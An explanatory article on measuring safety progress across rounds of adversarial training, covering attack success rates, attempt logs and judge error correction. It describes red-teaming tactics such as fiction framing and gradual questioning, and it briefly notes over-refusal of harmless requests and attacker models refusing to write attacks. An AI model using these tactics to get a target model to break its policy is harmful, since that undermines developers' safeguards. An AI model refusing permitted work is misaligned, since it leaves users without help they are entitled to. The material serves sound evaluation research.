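# Measuring progress in repeated adversarial safety training of language models

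## What a training cycle is and what can be measured in it

Repeated adversarial safety training is a method of making a language model harder to misuse. People or other models write prompts that get the current version to break its safety policy, the document that says what it must not produce. Reviewers label the responses, the developer trains the model on the results, and the attacks begin again on the new version. One pass through these steps is called a round, or cycle. The model under attack is called the target model. Its starting version is M0, the version produced by round 1 is M1, and so on.

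After every round, the developer will want to know whether the model has become safer, and by how much. The obvious way is to count failures, but the training loop itself makes that count easy to misread.

### One round, step by step

An assistant might have a rule that it may answer general questions about investing but must not give financial advice. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote almost the same rule for Sparrow, a DeepMind chat model, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

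An attacker is a person or model that writes prompts to make the target model break its policy. Suppose an attacker asks M0 for a short story in which a broker tells a retired client where to put her savings. This request is an adversarial prompt, an input meant to elicit a forbidden response, and it hides the forbidden question in fiction. M0 writes the story, and the broker in it names a real company and urges the client to buy its shares.

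A reviewer reads the prompt and the response against the policy and labels the response unsafe. This takes some judgement, since the policy may not cover advice spoken by a character, and another reviewer might label the response safe. When there are thousands of responses to label, a team may replace human reviewers with a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe.

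The reviewer then writes a better response, in which the broker asks about the client's debts, explains why putting everything into one stock is risky, and makes no particular recommendation. Sometimes a model drafts the label or response and a person only checks it. The correction share is the fraction of reviewed items whose label or response a human had to change before the team could use it.

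The developer then trains M0 on this item and many others to get M1. Alignment training is any fine-tuning on demonstrations, preferences or rewards to make a model follow its policy.

- Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations. The developer pairs the prompt with the corrected story and adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce that text. Somebody has to write or select a good response for every prompt.
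- Preference training uses comparisons. A reviewer looks at two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best, and training makes the model favour responses like the chosen one. Some methods do this directly; others first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which response people would pick.
- Reinforcement learning needs no model answer. The target model writes its own responses, a reward model or judge scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

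Developers can combine these methods. Glaese and colleagues fine-tuned Sparrow on good dialogues, trained reward models on preferences and on rule violations, and then used the scores from both in reinforcement learning.

The attacker now tries again. Because M1 keeps share tips out of its stories, the attacker drops the fiction and asks a series of ordinary questions about two companies, each a little closer to asking for a recommendation. This is an adaptive attack, which is an attack developed against the specific model or defence under test. If M1 ends up recommending a share, the conversation becomes material for round 2. The team should also ask M1 for something harmless that resembles the old attack, such as a story about a broker who misses his train. If M1 refuses, the training has produced over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

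Researchers usually summarize a round of attacks by its attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that obtain a forbidden response. Some papers call it the violation rate. People trying to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally count goals rather than attacks. An attacker who needs fifty attempts to get one stock tip may therefore have a success rate of 100%, because the one goal was met.

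### Where the loop came from

The idea is older than chat models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked with image classifiers that made confident mistakes after tiny changes to an image. They trained a classifier on clean and altered images, and kept generating new alterations to target its current version.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the procedure as a single optimisation problem:

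min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. The attacker picks a change δ from a set S of allowed changes, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the average of that worst-case loss as small as possible. If the loss stays small for the worst change in S, no allowed attack can fool the network on that data.

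Safety training of language models follows the same pattern without the guarantee. Attackers find some prompts that work, but nobody knows whether these are the worst ones. There is also no obvious choice of S. An image attack may change each pixel by a small fixed amount, whereas a person attacking a chat model can write anything. A low attack success rate therefore describes only how the model performed against the attackers who tried.

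In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers attack an offensive-language classifier, retrained it on the messages that got past it, and repeated the process. Red teaming of chat models, in which attackers converse with a model to draw out bad responses, followed the same cycle. For Sparrow, participants saw one rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and recorded whether it had. The developers trained a reward model on these labels, used it to help improve Sparrow, and had participants attack the improved version.

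In more recent work, the attacker is a model that trains alongside the target. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that the usual loop always lags because attackers study a frozen model and overfit to weaknesses that the next version no longer has. They trained one model to alternate between attacker and defender, updating it in both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) proposes a separate attacker and defender, because when they share weights the two objectives can become entangled and the attacker may learn to refuse to write attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a dedicated attacker at OpenAI against a population of defenders. When both sides train continuously there are no natural rounds, but saved versions of the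 target can serve as M1, M2 and so on.

### Three things that change between rounds

Suppose attackers break M0 with 40% of their prompts in round 1, and break M2 with 25% of theirs at the start of round 3. Two rounds of training may have produced this drop of more than a third, but the attackers may also have changed. If they are new to the job, the 25% rate makes the model look safer than it is, whereas if they have spent two rounds learning how the model behaves, it understates the improvement. The reviewers may also have become stricter or more lenient about what counts as a failure.

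The failure rate F(M, P, J) is the share of prompts in a set P to which model M gives a response that fails under labelling standard J. The rate was F(M0, P1, J1) in round 1 and F(M2, P3, J3) in round 3. The model, the prompts and the labelling standard all differ, so we cannot attribute the gap between 40% and 25% to the training alone.

The image classifiers of 2014 give a clean demonstration of how much the choice of attacks matters. Goodfellow and colleagues generated attacks for the original network and for the adversarially trained one, and tried each set on both. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, and these were the error rates:

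| | Attacks made for the original network | Attacks made for the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 89.4% | 40.9% |
| Retrained network | 19.6% | 17.9% |

Retraining reduced error by about 70 percentage points on the attacks in the left-hand column and by 23 on those in the right-hand column. Only the attacks differ between the columns. Both use the same two networks and the same labelling standard, since every image has a known digit on it. The left-hand column makes retraining look better because its attacks are suited to the original network's weaknesses. A safety team gets a more extreme version of this effect if it tests M1 only on the prompts that broke M0. M0 fails on all of them by construction, so almost any change to the model will look like progress.

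Chat responses, unlike images of digits, have no known correct label to check against, so a shift in labelling is harder to notice. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats harmfulness as not directly observable and attack success as one way to measure it. Red-teaming papers use different criteria for attack success.

Keeping the same judge does not fully solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give a forbidden response to half of the prompts, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The rate that the judge reports will on average be

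reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true failure rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of bad responses that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. In their example one system comes out at 46% and the other at 60%. Working backwards, the judge must catch 76% of the first system's bad responses and wrongly flag 16% of its good ones, against 90% and 30% for the second. Overall accuracy is identical, and the apparent difference in safety is entirely the judge's doing.

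Now suppose the two systems are M0 and M1. Retraining changes how a model writes, which may change the judge's errors, so a team could see a gain or loss of 14 points even if training did not change the true failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study with errors that depended on the model. Its judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

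The remedy, as far as there is one, is to hold two of the three terms still and vary the third. For the labelling standard, a team can keep anchor items: a fixed set of prompts with stored responses, which reviewers or the judge relabel every round. The stored responses never change, so a lasting shift in their labels means that the standard has moved. (Anchor items do not catch the problem in the last two paragraphs, because stored responses cannot show how a judge handles the new model's style. For that someone has to check the judge on fresh responses from each version.)

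The team keeps the attacks fixed by running every version of the model on the same prompts, then compares F(M0, P, J) with F(M2, P, J). These prompts have to stay out of training. A validation set also stays out of training, but the team uses it to choose between candidate models, such as three versions of M1 with different training settings. That choice favours whichever candidate happens to do well on the set. A held-out test set is used for neither training nor choosing, so it gives a fairer estimate for the chosen version.

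### Four questions for every round

A fixed test becomes less useful as attackers adopt methods it does not include. Testing with new attacks each round keeps up with attackers but makes results hard to compare between rounds. A team needs both kinds of measurement because it has four different things to find out.

The first step should be to test whether the model learned this round's data. In the example, this means giving M1 the broker story again, along with the other prompts from round 1. If M1 still gives share tips, something went wrong in the training or the labels. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because M1 may have learned only to withhold tips in response to that one story.

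The team can measure whether the model still resists earlier attacks. M3 may resist the string of innocent questions from a later round but fail against the broker story that M1 had learned to handle, because training on new material can undo the effects of old training. An average over all attacks can hide this loss, so the team has to rerun the attacks from each earlier round and report the results for each round separately.

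Resistance to attacks that were not in the training data matters most for safety after release, and it is easy to measure wrongly. If there are fifty versions of the broker story, with different names and sums of money, and forty go into training and ten into the test set, a good score on those ten mainly shows that the model recognises the story. The fifty versions form a prompt family, a group of prompts that share a template, tactic or source, and the whole family must go into either the training set or the test set. Even a carefully separated test set contains only attacks that people have already thought of, so the measurement should also include fresh adaptive attacks on the new model.

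The last thing to measure is how much usefulness the model loses. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's announcement of its attacker model, cautions that a model can look safer because it refuses more requests or has become less capable. Glaese and colleagues similarly note that an assistant that declines everything is harmless but of little use. They therefore reported two numbers for each version of Sparrow: how often people got it to break its rules, and how often people preferred its responses to those of simpler versions. When they trained only for preferred responses, people liked the responses much more, but the model broke its rules more often. Liu and colleagues penalize needless refusals during training by having their attacker also rewrite harmless requests to look dangerous. When the defender refuses one, the attacker earns a reward and the defender loses points.

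## Collecting adversarial prompts so that rounds can be compared

Fresh attacks are the hardest part of a round to keep consistent. Attackers choose their own words, some are far more skilled than others, and most improve with practice. A team can still keep their working conditions the same in every round and record what they do.

### Who attacks

Crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks online, can produce thousands of attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 of them to attack models built by the AI company Anthropic. But crowdworkers may not know enough to judge the models' answers. Some asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether these workers could tell if the instructions would work.

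Experienced attackers find failures that other methods miss. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used human attackers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. Against one defended model, these attackers achieved 75% of their goals, while six automated methods combined achieved 10%. The gap is partly due to different rules, since the humans could converse over several turns and the automated methods had a single message. Skill at attacking is different from knowledge of a subject. The same people had trouble extracting specialist biology from a model within 30 minutes, and the researchers had to lift the time limit.

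Prompting a language model to write the attacks is cheaper. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of different characters and had it write harmful requests from each one's point of view. They chose a model with weak safety training because a model with stronger training may refuse to write the requests. Most automated methods instead rewrite a fixed list of seed prompts, and Diao and colleagues found that the rewritten prompts stay close to the seeds in meaning.

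Developers can also train an attacker model, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. An attacker model's skill changes with every update, so it needs a version number, as the target does. Unlike a human attacker, a saved version can attack M0 and M3 without having learned anything in between, but it will miss attacks invented after it was saved.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends automated attacks for breadth and human attackers for depth. This is sensible if the team reports the two success rates separately. Otherwise a round could look safer only because it used more automated attacks. It also matters whether human attackers work alone or in teams. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies earlier exercises by this and by the number and expertise of the attackers.

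### Instructions, tries and pay

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the instructions and the number of attack rounds can significantly change what red teaming finds. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions loose. Workers wrote a short description of their plan, then tried to make an assistant behave badly in conversation, on one topic per attack. The researchers suggested topics but left "harmful" undefined. This freedom produced some surprises, including a small group of attacks about animal abuse. It also left gaps, such as the absence of attacks asking for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python.

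The alternative is to assign goals. Li and colleagues worked from a public list of 240 harmful requests. A team that does this knows how many goals it has attempted in each category and can reuse them every round, but someone must first check them against the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten published prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one of them would clearly violate the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. Answering the two harmless prompts would raise a model's attack success rate even though it doesn't violate the policy.

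The number of tries can matter more than the model does. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 5% chance of success, ten tries achieve the goal 40% of the time and twenty tries 64%. A team that doubles the limit from ten to twenty between rounds will therefore measure a much higher success rate per goal even if the model hasn't changed. Chouldechova and colleagues found a much larger mismatch in a published comparison, where one attack method scored 89% with 392 tries per goal and the other scored 31% with one. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of achieving the goal.

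Attackers sometimes get extra attempts that are easy to overlook. Ganguli and colleagues showed workers two responses after every message and had them continue from the more harmful one, which gave the model two chances to fail at each turn. Li and colleagues limited each attacker to 30 minutes, but some goals got more attempts than others. They brought in a second attacker if the first partly succeeded, and sometimes a third if a reviewer rejected an apparent success.

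Pay affects what attackers write. In the Anthropic study, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some wrote a single request with two blanks and kept refilling them. The few workers hired through another platform, Upwork, earned $20 an hour, which removes that incentive. A bonus for each success would again encourage repetition, since the easiest way to earn a second bonus is to repeat the attack that earned the first. A trained attacker model has the same problem if its reward counts only successes.

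### The attempt log

Suppose that a team tests the rule against financial advice with two tactics, fiction and a gradual series of questions. These are invented results for two rounds:

| Tactic | Round 1 attempts | Round 1 successes | Round 2 attempts | Round 2 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 100 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Gradual questions | 100 | 20 | 380 | 57 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 400 | 65 |

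Fiction worked 40% of the time in both rounds, and the success rate of gradual questions fell from 20% to 15%. If the team saved only the successful prompts, it would see successes with fiction drop from 40 to 8 and successes with gradual questions rise from 20 to 57. It would wrongly conclude that training had fixed the first weakness and worsened the second.

The overall success rate fell from 30% to 16%, mostly because attackers switched to the tactic that works less often. If they had split their attempts evenly again, the round 2 rate would have been 27.5%. To detect this kind of shift, the log has to include failed attempts and record the tactic used in each.

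Public datasets often lack this information. Li and colleagues released 537 successful conversations, which are useful for studying tactics but can't be used to calculate a success rate. Diao and colleagues filtered their prompts by predicted success against six small models. A high success rate on those prompts shows that attacks selected for working on some models also work on others, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

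A usable log needs at least the following:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every attempt in full, including failures and abandoned conversations | Gives the denominator |
| Attacker identity, or the version of an attacker model | Separates the attacker's skill from the model's weakness |
| Date, order within the session, time and queries spent | Reveals practice and tiredness, and allows later measurement of effort |
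| Goal and harm category, written down before the attack | Lets the team classify attempts that obtained nothing |
| Tactic and prompt family | Reveals changes in the mix, and keeps related prompts together when the team splits the data |
| Target model version, system prompt, temperature and any filters | Identifies the system that the attacker actually faced |
| Instructions, try limit, pay and permitted tools | Shows whether the conditions changed |

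Li and colleagues asked attackers to pick one main tactic for each successful attack, which is simple but doesn't record when tactics were combined. Allowing several labels takes little extra effort. Ganguli and colleagues published failed attacks, attacker IDs and the plans written beforehand, but not the date or order of each attack, so outsiders cannot check whether individual workers got better.

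### Crowdworkers against twelve models

The Anthropic study remains a useful model for collection, though its target models are long out of date. It compared three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types at each size:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt;
- the same model with fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a version that drafted sixteen responses and showed the two that a preference model scored as least harmful;
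- a version trained by reinforcement learning to score well with that preference model.

Workers made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli and colleagues assigned the workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they faced. Most of the twelve models received between 1,000 and 3,100 attacks. The largest model with the fourteen-example prompt received 17,739, because the researchers trained the preference model on comparisons from those conversations. It therefore roughly corresponds to M0, and the reinforcement-learning version to M1.

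The version that chose among sixteen drafts was the hardest to attack by the workers' ratings, although it often stayed harmless by being evasive. The fourteen-example prompt made no discernible difference. Earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that it worked well, but the researchers thought those test prompts might have been less adversarial than live attackers. Larger reinforcement-learning models were harder to attack according to an automatic harmlessness score, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The score is less reliable here because it came from the preference model that the reinforcement-learning versions were trained to satisfy.

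About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and a few were much more effective than the rest. To check that this had not distorted the comparison, the researchers fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

result = target model + attacker + harmfulness of the plan + platform + error

The attacker term accounts for differences in workers' skill, so that a model does not look weak merely because strong workers attacked it. The main results held with this term included. Random assignment could not rule out a difference in practice, however. The attacks used to train the preference model had to be collected before the versions that relied on it could be built, so workers may have had more practice by the time they attacked those versions.

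### A tournament with a fixed schedule

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled arrangement, an Amazon competition in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built defended versions of an Amazon coding model. The attackers tried to obtain insecure code, malicious code or help with cyberattacks. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, with at most five exchanges in each. Of the 20,000 conversations, 19,683 ran to completion. Because the organisers set the schedule, no attacker could dominate the data by making more attempts than the others, and the number of attempts was known for every pairing.

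The organisers then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model from outside the competition, on only those conversations in which the defender had responded safely. On public tests, the share of secure code rose from 72.6% to 86.0% after training on 9,942 conversations. In a separate run, the refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 57.1% to 73.9% after training on 13,336. These are gains of 13.4 and 16.8 percentage points; the paper's headline figures of 18.47% and 29.42% are relative to the starting scores.

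These gains are real, but the experiment cannot show how much the competition contributed to them, because Goyal and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of ordinary safety data. They tested whether the competing defenders stayed useful but reported no such test for the retrained Mistral model, so some of its extra refusals may be of harmless requests. They also conclude that the training data became more effective over successive tournaments, but their reported training runs pooled conversations from all the tournaments and so cannot test that claim.

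The competition also shows how attackers' choice of goals can make a trend hard to interpret. Successful attempts to get malicious code or cyberattack help fell from 12% of conversations in the first tournament to 5% in the second and 4% in the third. Goyal and colleagues credit the defenders, but they also report that most attackers found insecure code easier to obtain and later concentrated on it. Because the published percentages use all conversations as the denominator, fewer attempts at the harder goals would produce the same decline.

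Their proposed remedy is to score each attacker by the harmonic mean of the success rates in the different categories. An attacker with 50% in one category and 2% in another would score about 4%, while one with 26% in both would score 26%. An ordinary average would rate them equally.

### How the attackers change

Attackers' success rates can rise very quickly with practice. A Purdue University team in the Amazon competition redesigned its attacker between the second and third tournaments, and *ASTRA* (2025) reports that the attacker's success rate against one defender on questions about software security rose from 22% to over 90%. The defender may also have changed, but a developer looking only at those success rates would think it had become much less safe.

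Attackers' rankings also changed a lot between tournaments. Goyal and colleagues believe this was partly because the leaders had revealed their best attacks and the defenders had prepared for them. If only the final tournament counts, teams have a reason to save their best attacks for last. Counting every tournament reduces that incentive.

Losing one attacker can affect the success rate as much as any of this. Suppose that one attacker writes 80 of a team's 100 attacks and succeeds with half of them, while everyone else succeeds 10% of the time. The overall rate is 42%. If that attacker leaves and the others write all 100 attacks, the rate drops to 10% against the same model. Fatigue can have a similar but smaller effect, because tired attackers may repeat old ideas or give up early. A fall in success towards the end of each session, against an unchanged model, would be a sign of fatigue.

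### Measuring variety and coverage

A count of prompts says little about how much of the problem they explore. The simplest improvement is to count prompt families, and then to check whether one family dominates. Ecologists use a suitable measure for species:

effective number of families = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of prompts in family i. If 100 prompts fall evenly into ten families, the result is 10. If 91 belong to one family and the other nine have one prompt each, it is 1.2. Someone still has to decide what counts as a family, and software that groups similar prompts can only make a first draft.

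Distance measures avoid that decision but have other weaknesses. The Amazon organisers multiplied each attacker's success rate by a diversity score based on BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases. An attacker with 60% success and a diversity of 50 out of 100 would score 30, while one with 40% success and a diversity of 90 would score 36. This rewards varied wording, as the organisers intended, so it would also reward fifty paraphrases of the broker story.

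To compare meaning, the researchers turned each conversation into a vector, a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and measured the distance between pairs of vectors as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The average distance was 0.290 for conversations from the same attacking team and 0.321 for those from different teams. This supports their view that using several teams adds variety, though the difference is small and the paper gives no margin of error. The vectors also covered the defenders' replies, many of which were similar refusals, so measuring the attackers' messages alone would better show how varied the attacks are.

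Measuring coverage requires a table with harm categories as rows, tactics as columns and the number of attempts in each cell. Cells with few attempts deserve attention even when none succeeded, because ten independent failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 26%. A hundred independent failures lower that limit to 3%. A hundred copies of one template are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence of a low success rate.

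The table can only show gaps in categories that somebody thought to include. Reviewers who labelled 1,000 of the Anthropic attacks using a list of twenty topics often chose "Other". Staff had also found through informal testing that asking the model to play a malicious character worked, but the released data contains no attacks of this type. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a prepared list with open exploration, and a team could reserve part of every round for attacks that fit no existing cell.

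### Sending the same attackers to both models

The best way to keep changes in the attackers from distorting the comparison is to have them attack the old model again. In round 3, the team randomly assigns each new conversation to M0 or M2 without telling the attacker which. Instructions, time limits, pay and labelling rules are the same for both models.

In the earlier example, the success rate fell by 15 points, from 40% against M0 to 25% against M2. If the round 3 attackers break M0 55% of the time, they have become more skilled, and the real difference between the models for these attackers is 30 points. If they break M0 only 27% of the time, nearly all the apparent progress came from weaker attacks.

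It is better to assign a model at random to each conversation than to each person. If each person faces only one model, several of the strongest attackers may be assigned to the same one by chance. When everybody faces both, the team can subtract each person's success rate on the new model from their rate on the old one and average the differences. Averaging by person also stops the busiest attackers from deciding the result. The uncertainty estimate should reflect the number of attackers as well as the number of attacks, because a thousand conversations from five people still sample only five people's skills.

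Hiding the model's identity may not work for long. The Purdue team matched anonymous defenders across tournaments by the wording of their refusals, and a human attacker could recognise M2 in the same way. Attackers may also try a trick from one model on the other, so the log should record the order of their conversations. The old model does not need half of the conversations; one in five may be enough if the team collects many.

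Attackers who split their time between models also learn less about M2 than they would by attacking it all day, and its worst weaknesses may take a full day to find. The team should therefore run separate sessions in which attackers know they are attacking only M2, and keep those results out of the comparison with M0.

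## Labelling responses with the same standard in every round

Even when the same attackers test both models, the results aren't comparable if reviewers count different things as failures. Reviewers may gradually change how they apply a policy even if its wording stays the same for years, because attackers keep finding cases that the wording does not settle.

### From a policy to a label

The team has to turn the rule against financial advice into instructions that two strangers would apply in the same way. A labelling rubric defines each label, gives examples on both sides of each boundary, and records how the team decided earlier hard cases. For the broker story, the team might decide that a character's advice counts as financial advice if it names a real investment and the reader could act on it.

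The simplest rubric has two labels, safe and unsafe. It gives a failure rate directly, but a response that names one share gets the same label as a full plan for moving a pension into it. Graded labels distinguish the two. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) had judges choose between a refusal, a safe alternative and a harmful disclosure, rate severity as low, medium or high, and note any disclaimer. Only harmful disclosures count towards the attack success rate, and a team can use the severity ratings to see whether the remaining failures are getting milder.

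A graded scale still needs a cut-off, and researchers put it in different places. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) and *ADVERSA* by Owiredu-Ashley (2026) both use five levels, with partial compliance at level 3. The first study counts level 3 as harmful, while the second counts an attack as successful only if the response reaches level 4. A response that explains in general terms how to choose shares could therefore count as a failure in the first study but not in the second. A team that stores the grades can report failure rates for both cut-offs.

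The rubric also has to specify whether an answer must be correct to count as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers judged whether the model complied, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. People without specialist knowledge can apply this rule, but it counts some useless answers as failures.

Reviewers should be able to mark a response as borderline, because a forced guess hides that the rubric is unclear. Two people should independently label at least a random sample of responses, without knowing which model wrote them. A third person then settles disagreements and borderline items (adjudication) and adds the reasons to the rubric. The team should keep both original labels so it can still see how often the reviewers disagreed. Reviewers who also rewrite bad responses should save their labels first.

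### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers can agree often simply because most responses are safe. Suppose that they label the same 100 responses:

| | Reviewer B: unsafe | Reviewer B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer A: safe | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90. But each of them calls 10% of responses unsafe, so if they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have said "unsafe" 1% of the time and "safe" 81% of the time. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers achieved:

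κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The modest score reflects real disagreement, as the reviewers agreed on only 5 of the 15 responses that at least one of them thought unsafe.

If each reviewer had called half of the responses unsafe, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa can therefore fall from round to round because the model is improving and unsafe responses are becoming rare, even if the reviewers are as careful as before. To track the reviewers, a team should calculate kappa on the same set of responses in every round.

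### Three judges and fifteen conversations

Agreement between automated judges needs the same care. In ADVERSA, a fine-tuned attacker model held conversations of up to ten turns with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models then acted as judges and scored every reply from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). None saw the others' scores, and the median score decided the result.

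In the conference version, *ADVERSA* by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, Claude and GPT-5.2 gave the same score to 59.8% of replies, Gemini and GPT-5.2 to 51.8%, and Claude and Gemini to 40.9%. These raw percentages include agreement by chance. Correcting for chance, using the published distribution of scores and a version of kappa for several raters, gives a kappa of only about 0.2.

Most of the disagreement was about whether a refusal was hard or soft, which does not affect the attack success rate. All three judges gave a 4 or 5 to each of the four successful attacks. Teams that use graded labels should report agreement at their chosen cut-off as well as on the full scale.

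It is unclear whether the judges read only the latest reply, as Owiredu-Ashley reports, or the whole conversation, as the conference version says. The difference matters for gradual attacks, because the meaning of a reply can depend on earlier turns. "The second one looks stronger" is harmless by itself, but it is a share tip when it follows five questions about two companies.

The rubric needs a separate label for turns in which the attacker fails to attack. If reviewers label these turns "safe", the target gets credit for resisting attacks that never took place. Owiredu-Ashley trained a dedicated attacker because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. The dedicated attacker still refused on 3 of the 41 turns meant for Gemini. In earlier 30-turn trials, it began to drift off task after about 15 turns and eventually thanked the target for its insights.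 A shorter turn limit and an instruction to stay on task reduced these failures.

Four of the 15 conversations (27%) ended in a successful attack, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 55%. Because the interval is so wide and each model faced each goal only once, the results cannot be used to rank the models. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges this and had planned 6,000 conversations, but could not afford them.

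### Checking judges against people

The three judges could have agreed perfectly and still been wrong. Early comparisons with human labels were encouraging. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 88 of 100 responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much larger and much less encouraging. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The outside labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz, and when the researchers rechecked 90 of the assignments they agreed on 95%. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm, which rules 78% out.)

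The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better on average. On plain harmful requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% to 58% depending on the target model, with Llama-3.1-8B the lowest and Gemma-27B the highest. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they were almost unanimous and still wrong.

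The title slightly overstates how inaccurate the judges are. StrongREJECT had already filtered out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label, so the judges' accuracy on a whole test would be much higher. But once a model refuses most attacks, its failure rate depends largely on the responses that are hard to label.

A judge's sensitivity, or true positive rate, is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task had a sensitivity of 0.974, while three general language models had sensitivities from 0.06 to 0.65. The least sensitive model missed about 94% of the unsafe responses, so it would make almost any target look safe.

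As failures become rarer, specificity matters more. The figures below are for 1,000 responses and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95:

| Truly unsafe | Correct flags | False flags | Observed failure rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 39.0% | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 13.5% | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% | 0% |

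The judge has the same error rates in every row. It works well enough for M0, but by a late round most of the responses it flags are harmless, and even a perfect model would appear to fail 5% of the time.

### Correcting the observed rate

If the team knows both error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the earlier equation for a judge's reported rate, solved for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

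Suppose that the observed failure rate falls from 8% for M1 to 6% for M2. With the judge from the table, the corrected rates are

- M1: (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%
- M2: (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%

The observed rate fell by a quarter, and the corrected rate by two thirds.

The corrected numbers are far less certain than they look. If the team estimated the judge's error rates from 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses labelled by humans, and tested each model on 1,000 prompts, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of 0 to 8% for M1 and 0 to just under 6% for M2. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, so labelling 1,000 safe responses instead of 100 would narrow the interval for M1 to between about 1% and 6%. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed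 labelling budget, the team would label about eight safe responses for every unsafe one.

Resampling is another way to get an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of automated peer review, recalculated its corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A safety team could resample whole prompt families or attackers in the same way.

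If the judge makes the same errors on both models, the difference between M1 and M2 is more certain than either rate, because a mistake in the estimated specificity shifts both corrected rates by nearly the same amount and mostly cancels. But if M2 writes clearer refusals, the judge's specificity on its responses might be 0.97 instead of 0.95. M2's observed rate of 6% would then correct to 3.4%, almost the same as M1's 3.5%.

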